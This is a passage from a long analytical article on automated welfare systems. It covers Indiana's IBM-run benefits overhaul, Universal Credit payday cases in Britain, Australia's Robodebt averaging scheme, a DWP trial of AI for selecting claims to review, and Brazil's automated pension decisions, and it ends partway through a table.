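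The recession may explain part of the fall in enrolment. The estimated fall in SNAP enrolment averaged about 10% over the first three years, but it drops to between 6% and 7% when Wu and Meyer also control for local unemployment. The estimated fall in Medicaid enrolment drops from 3% to 1.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The TANF estimate changes much less.

The estimates also combine the effects of several changes Indiana made in the same months. The state brought in a private contractor, moved work to distant call centres, digitised its paper files and became less tolerant of errors. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of outsourcing, and a better-run system might have done much less damage.

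### Why cash aid fell most

One year after a county received the system, it had 15% fewer people on SNAP, 24% fewer on TANF and 4% fewer on Medicaid than expected from the trend in comparison counties. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences mainly to renewal, when recipients of all three benefits must periodically prove that they still qualify by submitting a new form and documents and sometimes doing another interview.

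The table gives the usual renewal intervals and the system's effect on monthly entry and exit rates. The entry rate is the share of non-recipients in the county who join a programme each month, and the exit rate is the share of recipients who leave.

| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fall in enrolment after one year | 15% | 24% | 4% |
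| Entry rate before automation | 0.85% | 0.18% | 0.52% |
| Change in entry rate (percentage points) | −0.055 | −0.029 | −0.036 |
| Exit rate before automation | 5.9% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Change in exit rate (percentage points) | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 |

Entry fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, but exits rose sharply for SNAP and TANF and barely rose for Medicaid. TANF recipients deal with the agency most often because they must also report every change in income between renewals, and each contact was another chance to lose a document or miss a call. Medicaid recipients renew once a year, and hospitals have a financial reason to help them.

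TANF recipients are poorer on average than people on the other programmes, so they might have coped less well with the new system. Wu and Meyer tested this by following 31,500 people who received all three benefits just before the rollout. Over the next three years, automation reduced this group's TANF enrolment by about 10% and its SNAP enrolment by 4.5%, while its Medicaid enrolment barely changed. The same people, with the same education and telephone access, kept one benefit and lost another, which is good evidence that the programmes' procedures mattered.

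Renewal explains the gap between Medicaid and the other two programmes better than the gap between TANF and SNAP. TANF's entry rate was already low and fell by 16%, compared with 6% for SNAP, so some of TANF's larger loss came from families who never got onto the programme.

### Losing people at entry and at exit

Economists disagree about whom paperwork screens out. Some argue that a tedious application directs benefits to the poorest by deterring people who do not need the money much and whose time is worth more elsewhere. Others argue that it keeps out people who are ill, poorly educated or overwhelmed, who are often the poorest. Wu and Meyer found both effects in Indiana, at different points in a claim.

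People who joined SNAP in the automated counties were needier than the trend in comparison counties predicted. Their earlier incomes were 8.9% lower than expected, and they were more likely to have a disabled household member. This suggests that the new system deterred better-off applicants. But people who left SNAP were also needier than expected. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower, they were more likely to have a disabled household member, and they had received SNAP for 9% longer.

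Wu and Meyer explain this by the different people present at each stage. Many applicants have only a temporary or modest need. In September 2007, new SNAP recipients had an average income of about $25,200 in the tax records, adjusted to a family of four, compared with $14,900 for everyone already enrolled. People who reach renewal have usually depended on the benefit for longer. A burden that screens out both the best-off and the worst-off will therefore mostly deter the best-off at application and remove the worst-off at renewal.

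A measure based on everyone who remains enrolled hides the second effect. A hypothetical programme starts with 1,000 recipients, half of them needier and half less needy. In a normal year, 300 people leave and 300 similar people join, so the total and the mix stay the same.

| | Needier | Less needy | Share needier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Leave in a normal year | 100 | 200 | 33% |
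| Join in a normal year | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Leave in the automated year | 140 | 210 | 40% |
| Join in the automated year | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Enrolled after the automated year | 450 | 400 | 53% |

The programme has lost 15% of its recipients, and the needier group's share has risen from 50% to 53%. That share rose because 90 less needy people never joined, even though 40 more people than usual in the needier group lost their benefit at renewal. An official who looked only at the share would conclude that the agency had targeted its money better. Wu and Meyer found the same pattern in the real SNAP figures. The people who remained enrolled had incomes 2.8% lower than expected, so targeting appeared to have improved slightly.

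The drop in better-off recipients might be a gain if some of them did not qualify. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which fits the state's aim of reducing fraud and error. However, the data do not identify counties, so they cannot show whether the fall happened where IBM ran the system.

The change among new recipients may also have a less favourable explanation. Someone who lost SNAP at renewal and successfully reapplied counts as a new recipient, and Wu and Meyer think such returns explain why SNAP's entry rate recovered quickly. If returning recipients were poorer than first-time applicants, they would make new recipients look needier even if the system had deterred nobody. The results for TANF and Medicaid mostly agree with those for SNAP but are less precise.

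Other research supports the distinction between applying for benefits and renewing them. Wu and Meyer cite a 2019 experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in which the burden of applying for SNAP kept out people who were less needy. By contrast, in *Program Recertification Costs* (2021), Homonoff and Somerville found that people who lost SNAP because the agency had scheduled their renewal interview late were as needy as the average recipient. Most returned quickly, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year.

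### Neediness and complexity

Wu and Meyer measured how needy people were, but the records do not include how complex their claims were. A person who lives alone with no income is very needy but may have a simple claim, while a couple with three part-time jobs between them may be better off but have far more to prove.

Some results nevertheless suggest that claims with more to verify fared worse. The TANF exit rate rose by 1.75 percentage points in cases that included an adult but did not rise in child-only cases. Adults on TANF have to document work and wages, while child-only cases rarely include any income. SNAP and Medicaid enrolment also fell less in counties with high unemployment, perhaps because more recipients there had no earnings to report.

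The proportion of new Medicaid recipients with a disabled person in the household fell by one percentage point, from about 12%, although it rose among new SNAP recipients. Medicaid is the programme in which a disabled applicant may have to supply medical evidence, and "failure to submit medical information" was one of the agency's standard reasons for refusal. This requirement is a plausible explanation for the fall, but Wu and Meyer did not test it.

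*Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, an earlier poster of Wu's preliminary results, comes closer to addressing household complexity. It lists people who live with non-relatives among those more likely to lose benefits, along with people who have disabilities or less education. The published paper does not repeat the finding about non-relatives, so that finding deserves less weight.

People with complicated lives may also have missed out on other help. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by nearly 3% in the automated counties, although IBM had no part in running it. Wu and Meyer suggest that local caseworkers used to tell people about such programmes. But the fall could also mean that the automated counties were diverging from the others for unrelated reasons, in which case the main estimates would be slightly too large.

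### Ending the contract

By March 2009 the state had sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly filed documents and late decisions. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) describes what followed. In July the two sides agreed on a plan to correct the problems. Soon afterwards the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote to the state about complaints of wrongful terminations and of refusals without proper notice of the right to appeal. In October the state gave notice that it would end the contract in December.

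The replacement was a hybrid system, which officials at first called "Plan B". According to IBJ's *Indiana releases details of new welfare system*, the agency assigned each team of five to ten workers to a particular county's cases, so that someone was responsible for each problem. Special teams dealt with elderly and disabled people who needed more personal attention. Claimants could still use the telephone and online services. The hybrid started in ten south-western counties in January 2010.

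This design gave staff responsibility for difficult claims and kept the convenience of remote processing for other claimants, which is close to what supporters of automation promise. Wu and Meyer did not evaluate it separately. The gap in SNAP enrolment began to close around the time of the July 2009 plan, while IBM was still in charge, and closed more slowly after the contract ended.

Four years after IBM's system ended, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties than in the others. SNAP enrolment was 3% lower, though that difference was not statistically significant. The TANF gap had disappeared, probably because time limits had already moved most of the original recipients off the programme. The lasting Medicaid effect is the least robust of the main results. It is not statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allow for the possibility that neighbouring counties,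 which received the system together, also shared other experiences.

### IBM's defence

IBM blamed the recession, severe floods in 2008 and an unexpected surge of applications for a new state health insurance plan. It also pointed out that Indiana had designed the move away from face-to-face meetings, and that state officials had praised the project. In December 2008 Daniels had called the new system far better than the old one.

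The trial judge, David Dreyer, largely agreed with IBM in 2012 and awarded it $52 million, though he wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case". He found that the project had saved administrative costs, reduced fraud and raised the proportion of recipients in work. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court reversed the main finding and held that IBM had materially breached the contract. It reasoned that IBM had not used the contract's procedures for reporting floods or an economic downturn, and had already received extra fees for the surge in applications. The court added that IBM presumably would not have signed the contract if it had thought the state's plan unworkable.

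These rulings concern who bore the risk under the contract and do not settle what caused the failures. Wu and Meyer's comparison is more useful for identifying the cause. The recession affected both groups of counties, and the results barely change when they exclude the 26 counties worst hit by the floods. Call centres also had problems immediately in the first 12 counties. Florida and Texas had already tried similar systems in 2004 and 2005, and applicants there had lost benefits after problems with remote interviews and paperwork. The recession probably made the backlog worse, but it can't fully explain the failures.

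IBM's complaint about the design is more convincing, because even well-trained operators would have struggled to help claimants if none of them was responsible for a case. In 2019 the Indiana Supreme Court upheld an award of $128 million to the state, which came to $78.2 million after deductions for money owed to IBM. The award included $125 million for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that the hybrid was a different and more expensive service that IBM had never agreed to provide. The hybrid needed more staff and office space, so the $125 million reflects part of the cost of what Indiana had tried to do without.

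### A right to reasons

Refusal notices gave a code and a standard phrase, such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income", without naming the missing document, so claimants who wanted to challenge a refusal first had to work out what had gone wrong. According to the ACLU of Indiana, Sheila Perdue, a disabled claimant, believed she had supplied everything when she left the agency. Months later the agency told her it would end her benefits because she had failed to cooperate.

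Perdue became the lead plaintiff in a class action that the Indiana Supreme Court decided in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The court held that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process, because people cannot prepare a defence without knowing the facts behind a decision. The agency had to explain what it had required of the claimant and how the claimant had fallen short. The judges expected this to help the agency as well, since claimants who know the reason can point out mistakes.

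The state won on other points. It could still refuse food stamps to an applicant who failed to cooperate. The trial court had also barred the agency from ending Perdue's benefits for failure to cooperate unless it gave her a caseworker or similar support. The Supreme Court agreed that disability law entitled her to reasonable accommodations, but held that these need not include a caseworker.

The ruling came more than two years after IBM's contract ended. The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with changes to the application process. On the day of the decision, however, IBJ reported that the organisation's lawyer said the problem with the notices had persisted under the modified system. Better notices also do little to reduce delays. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services told Eubanks that it might take an applicant a year to win a case, and that most people stop getting medical care while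 they wait.

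## Britain and Australia: automated rules and people with irregular pay

Many of Indiana's claimants lost benefits because a document had gone missing, but in Britain and Australia people lost money even when the agency held accurate figures for their pay. Both countries fed these figures from tax records into rules-based systems built on assumptions about when people earned the money. Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, counts whatever pay arrives in a fixed monthly period as that month's income. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed overpayments, spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Both rules work for someone who earns the same amount all year and is paid once in each monthly period.

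### A month that starts on the day of the claim

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates Universal Credit separately for each monthly "assessment period", with dates set by the day the person claimed. Someone who claims on the 15th always has periods that run from the 15th to the 14th. After each period a computer totals the claimant's allowances for living costs, children, rent, disability or caring, deducts part of any earnings, and pays the balance within seven days. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to DWP. If no report arrives, the software normally counts the earnings as nil.

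This spares most employees the work that the hotel cleaner in the first section had to do. They don't have to send in three months of payslips, and if their wages fall, their next benefit payment rises without a phone call. But the system counts wages in the month they arrive, whatever period of work they cover.

Parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn a certain amount before their benefit falls. This is the "work allowance". At the rates given in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), it was £292 a month for a single parent who also received help with rent. Each pound above that reduced the award by 63p:

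award = maximum amount − 63% × (earnings − work allowance)

Suppose a single parent has a maximum amount of £1,000 and earns £800 a month. The contractual payday is the last day of the month, but the employer pays early if that day is a weekend or bank holiday. The parent claimed on the 31st, so each assessment period runs from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The table applies the 2020 rates to the 2018 calendar, in which 30 June was a Saturday.

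| Assessment period | Paydays in the period | Earnings counted | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | £800 | £680 |
| 31 May to 29 June | 31 May and 29 June | £1,600 | £176 |
| 30 June to 30 July | None | £0 | £1,000 |
| 31 July to 30 August | 31 July | £800 | £680 |

The parent's job, hours and salary have not changed, but the household has £976 to live on in July (the wage paid on 29 June plus the small award) and £1,800 in August, compared with £1,480 in an ordinary month. The two unusual awards total £1,176, compared with £1,360 for two ordinary ones. The £184 difference is 63% of one month's work allowance, which the parent could not use in the period with no earnings.

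Someone with these dates had four periods without a wage in 2018. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the yearly loss from four such shifts at £1,168, which is four times the full £292 allowance. Each pound of allowance is worth only 63p in benefit, so this overstates the cash loss, which is about £736.

### Johnson: a steady salary on the wrong date

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, applied for Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work. She was paid £472 a month, on the last working day. Jobcentre staff told her to complete the application there and then, and nobody warned her that the date could affect her payments. Three other mothers with paydays near the end of the month brought similar cases.

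Claire Woods received £1,281 for a period with no wages and £65 for a period with two wage payments. Her help with council tax depended on her award, so her council tax bill doubled in some months. She also refused a promotion and put off a career in occupational therapy, because the health service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She worked instead for a livestock auction that agreed to pay her in the first week of the month. For nine months, none of Erin Barrett's awards was based on one month's wage, and she fell about £1,800 behind with her rent.

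The claimants had no practical way to avoid the problem. Stewart and Barrett asked their employers for a different payday, but the employers would not run a separate payroll for a few people. Woods closed her claim and opened another, but a new claim within six months kept the old claim's dates. The regulations let officials replace tax data that was late or incorrect, but the employers had reported these payments accurately, so that power did not apply.

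HMRC's guidance asked employers who paid early to report the contractual payday rather than the actual payment date, which would have prevented the problem for some of these workers. A claimant's income could therefore depend on which date their employer reported.

DWP accepted that the result was arbitrary and served no purpose of the scheme. It argued that assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months, that clear rules always produce some hard cases, and that the calculation had to run automatically. The computer system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018. One official estimated that a new earnings calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and another estimated that letting assessment periods change would cost hundreds of millions. Correcting a claim by hand would take about an hour and a half, and the correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs.

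The lower estimates look modest per person. If 85,000 people were affected, the new calculator would have cost about £86 for each of them, while the parent in the example lost £736 a year. Correcting every claim once by hand would have taken 127,500 hours, or roughly 80 full-time staff for a year. DWP had already found a workaround for some people whose missing wage would otherwise have triggered a separate limit on their benefits.

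A lower court had ruled for the claimants in 2019. The regulation says that earnings are "based on" the amounts received, and the court read this as allowing an adjustment whenever those amounts did not reflect the month's work. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in June 2020 because officials would have had to consider whether every bonus, commission and advance payment needed an adjustment, in a scheme that Parliament meant a computer to run.

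The judges nevertheless held unanimously that DWP had acted irrationally by refusing to make a narrow exception. This is a demanding legal test, met only if no reasonable minister would have made the same choice. Lady Justice Rose pointed out that everyone knows decades ahead which paydays will fall on a weekend or bank holiday, so software could move the second wage into the next period. The regulations already contained many exceptions. In 2012 officials had also told the minister that they were working on thresholds that would prompt an investigation when earnings changed sharply. The finished system did not include these thresholds, which would have provided a form of referral and might have picked up these cases without anyone complaining.

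Johnson therefore helps people whose regular pay the software wrongly treated as irregular. Rose contrasted them with claimants whose income is irregular, such as a tradesman who gets a lump sum after several months' work, and did not think it odd that they should have fewer work allowances. Lord Justice Underhill added that the ruling had no effect on the lawfulness of Universal Credit in general. The court expected DWP to improve its software and did not require it to assign officials to these cases.

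New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. An MP had asked about compensation for money already lost. The minister's answer, in Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020), explained that when two wages fell in the same assessment period, DWP would in future move one of them to another period.

People who had lost money earlier could wait a long time to get it back. One hospital records assistant received no Universal Credit in four periods in 2020 because of double paydays. DWP agreed that her case matched Johnson's in every important respect, but argued that the ruling did not change the law for those periods, and a first tribunal accepted this in 2021. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge overturned that decision and ordered DWP to decide the four periods again. By then, three years had passed since the first refusal, and DWP still had to work out what it owed her.

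### Pantellerisco: paid every four weeks

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, who had dementia, and earned the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. Her total benefits came to more than the benefit cap, a legal limit that was £1,666.67 a month in her case. The cap does not apply to people who earn at least as much as they would for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. The regulations turn that into a monthly figure, but her employer paid her every four weeks:

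- Monthly threshold: 16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23
- Four weeks' pay: 16 × £8.21 × 4 = £525.44

She fell £43.79 short in 11 of every 12 assessment periods, and each time the cap cut her award by about £490. In the remaining period she was paid twice and the cap did not apply. Over a year she lost about £5,400, far more than the parent in the earlier example.

Working another hour and twenty minutes a week would have solved the problem, but her grandmother's care plan fixed her hours at 16 a week. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), which brought her case, reports in *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* that she also had childcare responsibilities and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. It adds that her employer could not switch her to monthly pay and that she had to use a food bank.

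The High Court ruled for her in 2020, a month after Johnson. The judge thought her case was even stronger because the problem arose in 11 months out of 12, and he noted that employers already reported to HMRC how often they paid each worker. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in October 2021 in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021).

Underhill, who had also sat in Johnson, gave the leading judgment. He reasoned that Johnson's employer paid by the calendar month, in line with the scheme's design, and that bank holidays had merely pushed some payments into the wrong assessment period. Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the assessment period at all. To help her, DWP would have to treat her as having received money that had not yet arrived. DWP warned that this would be difficult for people with fluctuating pay or several jobs, and the court accepted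 a real risk that assessments would become less reliable. Ministers had chosen to count actual receipts, both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations, and judges are reluctant to overturn such choices.

Her lawyers had also not proposed a detailed solution. When the judges asked for one, the lawyers suggested counting hours worked, as the older tax credits system had done. This would have meant abandoning the earnings test. Underhill said the court could have intervened if there had been a straightforward solution that it was irrational not to adopt.

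The distinction is harder to defend from the claimant's side. A 28-day pay cycle is as predictable as a bank holiday, and DWP already averaged some claimants' earnings by hand to decide whether they had to look for more work. CPAG had suggested using the same method for the cap. The objection that some people have several jobs on different pay cycles is a good reason not to automate a correction for everyone, but a weaker reason to refuse one to a person with a single job who is paid the same amount every four weeks.

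DWP chose a monthly period partly because about 75% of employees are paid monthly. But the High Court found that about 13% of new Universal Credit claimants had been paid four-weekly in their last job, and a further 58% had been on another regular non-monthly cycle. On these figures, the assumption of monthly pay suited the workforce much better than it suited claimants. Most claimants not paid monthly would lose far less than £5,400, since a different cycle often just moves benefit from one month to another. The serious losses occur at thresholds such as the cap. The number of people in Pantellerisco's position was not known, but the Court of Appeal accepted that it must be substantial.

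In August 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. According to CPAG, claimants can still argue that the rule breaches their human rights, because neither court decided that point. Otherwise they need ministers to change the regulations, or an employer with a different pay schedule. Pantellerisco found a job with the same hours and hourly rate that paid monthly, and the cap no longer applied.

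Meers cites another case from 2020, *Caine*, in which the formula for housing costs did not reflect a tenant's full rent for the year. The High Court did not find that irrational either. Together, *Caine* and *Pantellerisco* suggest that *Johnson* was an unusual success. Claimants are likely to win only if the effect is arbitrary, common and unavoidable, and a small change to the software would remove it.

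### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

CPAG wanted DWP to average earnings because its client's work was steady and only the timing of her paydays caused problems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged the earnings of people whose work was often irregular. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with their tax records. Recipients had declared their earnings each fortnight, because their entitlement depended on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. If the two did not agree and the person did not supply better evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights.

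Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and correctly declares no earnings for the other 13. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.) The person is entitled to the full A$600 for each fortnight without earnings, or A$7,800 in all.

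Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been only A$150 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing.

People who did break the rules could have the same annual total. The table compares three people who each earned A$26,000 in the year, received the full benefit for the second half, and declared no earnings in those six months.

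| When the person earned the A$26,000 | Real overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All before claiming | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Evenly through the year | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| All while on benefit | A$7,800 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with steady earnings, and it undercharges the one who concealed the most. An annual total can be a good reason to ask questions, since a mismatch may point to undeclared work, but it can't establish a debt. Carney adds that the government's own data contradicted the assumption that recipients had continuous and stable earnings. This is unsurprising, since many people claim a benefit for part of a year because their work has stopped.

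### Proving a debt wrong

Under Robodebt, the person who received the notice had to correct the average. According to Carney, this reversed the onus of proof, which should have rested on the government. The person in the example would have to find 13 fortnights of payslips, or bank statements showing the same payments, for a job that might have ended several years earlier, and submit them through an online system. If the employer had closed or the person had thrown the payslips away, the average stood.

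An official could have asked the employer for the payroll records, but Robodebt left that work to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had little money and no reason to have kept the documents. Davy notes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the notices went out without human involvement in individual cases, whereas Australia's later aged care system still sends an assessor to interview each person.

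Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. In a test case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared in November 2019 that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. The government had no evidence of what she had earned in each fortnight, so its decision that she owed money was legally irrational. This reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on an average alone. British judges also found irrationality in Johnson, but in a minister's refusal to change a rule rather than in an individual decision.

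The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". A further settlement in 2025, which cost A$548.5 million, brought the total to A$2.4 billion.

Individual appeals had exposed the flaw much earlier. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. The tribunal could therefore set aside one person's debt while the system kept sending the same kind of notice to others, and the method did not change until a case reached the Federal Court.

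The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not comply with the legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention that the law would need to change. The commission therefore attributed the harm to decisions by ministers and officials as well as to the software. It recommended that people affected by future automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and receive explanations in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms.

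Carney concludes that later reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but do too little to prevent or respond to errors that affect everyone at once. The tribunal cases support that view.

### Choosing which claims to review

Universal Credit's monthly calculation and Robodebt both applied fixed rules. In November 2026 it emerged that DWP is testing an AI model to help choose which Universal Credit claims staff should check for incorrect payments under its Targeted Case Reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

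If staff do decide every case, the test differs from Robodebt because an official will look at the evidence before anyone loses money. But the model would still influence who is reviewed, which can mean uploading months of bank statements and explaining individual payments. Someone whose claim proves to be correct keeps the same award, so figures on final decisions would not record the work or worry the review caused.

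DWP has given little information about whom its models select. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, disability or race. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and she gave no figures. Her answer is consistent with the test, since a check on accuracy is not a fraud investigation and staff stand between the model and the decision, but it does not help anyone judge whether selection is fair.

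The available evidence concerns an earlier model, which flags suspicious requests for advances, the payments that new claimants can ask for while they wait for their first award. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) records that in July 2025 a minister described this model as the only machine learning model that DWP was using at scale in live service. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that campaigns on the issue, had told MPs that an automated system for detecting fraud in these requests discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Its *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias. DWP published a fairness assessment of the advances model in July 2025.

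A model that flags one group more often is not necessarily wrong, because rates of fraud may differ between groups. A better test is to compare how often staff clear flagged people in each group. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that it flagged and staff then rejected. The 7,000 excludes flagged requests that staff approved, which would show how many honest applicants had to wait for a check and how often officials disagree with the model.

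The new model could be particularly likely to flag people with irregular pay, because their awards change more than other people's and it may treat large changes as a sign of an incorrect claim. Whether it does depends on the data and past cases DWP uses to build it. The department is also investing in up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff, nearly 40 times as many as it would have needed to correct every claim like Johnson's by hand for a year.

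## Brazil: automatic decisions on pensions and social assistance

Universal Credit and Robodebt misread pay that employers had reported accurately, but in Brazil many people claim pensions for work that no employer ever reported. The software that decides their claims relies partly on their own answers to questions in an app. The National Social Security Institute (INSS) pays retirement pensions, maternity pay, and benefits for the families of people who die or go to prison. It also handles claims for BPC, a monthly social assistance payment of one minimum wage for people on low incomes who are disabled or aged 65 or over. Brazil's federal audit court, TCU (2025), counted 6.3 million BPC recipients in December 2024.

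INSS made its first automatic decisions in September 2017, on retirement pensions for urban workers, and later added the other benefits. INSS wanted to shorten its queue of claims, and TCU (2023) confirmed that the agency lacked the capacity to process them. By 2022, software made about a quarter of the decisions on the main benefits it covered. INSS then set a target of 55% for the end of 2025.

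### From the app to a decision

Auditors from the federal comptroller's office set out the process in CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023):

1. The claimant applies through the Meu INSS app or a telephone line, answers a fixed set of questions, and attaches documents under labels such as "proof of special activity".
2. The software compares the answers with government records, above all the CNIS, a national register of jobs, pay and contributions. It tags the claim with codes for features that matter, such as a BPC claimant's absence from the register of low-income families.
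3. The tags, answers and attachments together may match one of several hundred "scenarios" that INSS has programmed. Each scenario triggers an action: the software refuses the claim, asks for more documents, or passes it to another program that can grant it.

The scenarios are rules written by people. INSS also has a machine learning tool that groups similar claims to help find new scenarios to automate. The software checks only whether the claimant has attached a file under a particular label and does not read the file.

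Six benefits had 623 scenarios in October 2025, 536 of them active, according to INSS's internal audit, *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026). INSS had no document that described them all, and its database listed little more than their names, so an official could not simply look up the rule behind a refusal by the software.

The software automatically refuses a retirement pension only if the claimant's total would fall short even after counting every period of work in the CNIS, including doubtful ones, and every period the claimant has added. This should filter out little besides hopeless claims, but only if claimants notice which jobs are missing from the register and enter the dates on the right screen. Ticking a box to say that they once worked on a farm, or attaching proof of it, does not change the total.

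Staff decide claims that involve teaching, disability, contributions to a public-sector pension or "special time", which means work with dangerous substances or conditions. They also handle claims after the software has asked for documents. Whether a claim reaches staff can also depend on the claimant's answers. INSS's auditors found two people who had answered "no" to the question about special time, a term the form did not explain, and then attached the employer's certificate that proves such work.

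### Farm work without a record

Brazil gives special pension treatment to small family farmers, traditional fishers, and people who tap rubber or gather forest products. They prove their work mainly through a self-declaration, which INSS then has to confirm.

A woman might have grown cassava for 20 years on a corner of her father-in-law's land and sold it for cash. She has to enter the size of the property, the area she works, her relationship to the land and its tax registration number on the form, which gives the names of some taxes only as initials. The tax number may identify her father-in-law, but it does not show who planted which part. She has no payslips from cash sales and no employer for the CNIS to list.

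The software checks the claimed period against other government records, such as the register for a federal family-farming programme. If a record covers the period, the software confirms it. If a record contradicts the claim, for example by showing that the claimant does not count as a family farmer, the software rejects the period. If it finds neither, it marks the period as pending. INSS's rules then require an official to search the databases by hand and, where necessary, ask the claimant for documents, allowing at least 30 days to reply.

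INSS's auditors listed nine claims for rural pensions and rural maternity pay in which this did not happen. The software marked some of the years as pending and refused the claim anyway, without asking for documents or sending it to staff. In two cases the missing years would have been enough for a pension:

| Declared farm work | Years the software confirmed | Years left pending | Total if proved |
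|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2025 | About 11 | About 5 | More than 16 |
| 1985 to 2025 | About 8½ | About 19½ | 28 |

The auditors did not report how many rural claims they examined, so the nine cases do not give an error rate. The cases also do not prove that the two people qualified, because an official might have found the evidence for the pending years too weak, but both people lost the chance to provide that evidence.

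In these Brazilian cases, the software detected the doubt and INSS had a rule for dealing with it, whereas the usual difficulty with referral is that software cannot recognise an unusual case. The automated process left out the step that would have sent the claim to an official, and refused the claim instead. In Norway, by contrast, a doubt in the register means that a parent has to apply for child benefit.

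Database matching can also confirm a claim with a record that doesn't fit it. In one case, a woman declared that she was a farmer, and the software confirmed some of her years from an entry in the fishing register because it accepted any supporting record without checking that it matched the work she had described. An official would probably have asked her whether she farmed, fished or did both.

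### Questions that decide the claim

The internal audit covered the 543,419 claims for the six benefits that software decided between January and June 2025. The software refused 280,231 of them. The auditors examined 261 refusals of pensions, maternity pay and family benefits, plus 36 refusals of a special pension for children harmed by the Zika virus before birth.

In 110 of the 261 refusals, the claim was refused because of information that conflicted with the claimant's documents or the CNIS. The auditors thought that with accurate answers these claims might have gone to staff, led to a request for documents, or succeeded, so the refusals were not necessarily wrongful. Some of the audit's counts are also inconsistent. It records conflicting information in 37 of 60 death pension claims but attributes 46 of the 60 refusals to such conflicts.

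An adult applied for a death pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died, and correctly identified themselves on the form as a legal representative. When the form then asked, "What is your relationship to the deceased person?", the adult gave their own relationship instead of the 11-year-old's, answering that they were a child of the deceased aged over 21. The software refused the claim. Other applicants answered "yes" when the form asked whether a dependant was legally emancipated, although the dependants were aged one, nine and twelve and the software had their ages.

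The software also decided death pension claims without reading the attached documents. Some claimants answered that they had no proof of having lived with the deceased as a couple, then attached some, and the software relied on that answer. In some cases INSS then wrote to say that the documents did not prove the relationship, although nobody had looked at them.

The Zika pension had the worst form. A family has to give up BPC to receive it, so INSS needs their agreement. Instead of asking for that, the form asked, "Did you opt for B60?", using INSS's internal code for the pension. In 24 of the 36 refusals, the applicant had answered "no". None of the 36 files gave a reason for the refusal, so a parent would have had even less information than Indiana's claimants, who at least received a standard phrase. In six months, the software granted 22 Zika pension claims and refused 541.

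### Refusals in 2021 and 2022

CGU had already noticed that refusals were rising. Its figures cover urban retirement pensions, urban maternity pay and BPC, but not rural claims. The appeal rates in the table are CGU's count of appeals divided by the number of refusals.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by software | 490,264 | 1,325,387 |
| Share refused | 41% | 65% |
| Decisions by staff | 3,643,512 | 4,080,077 |
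| Share refused | 53% | 50% |
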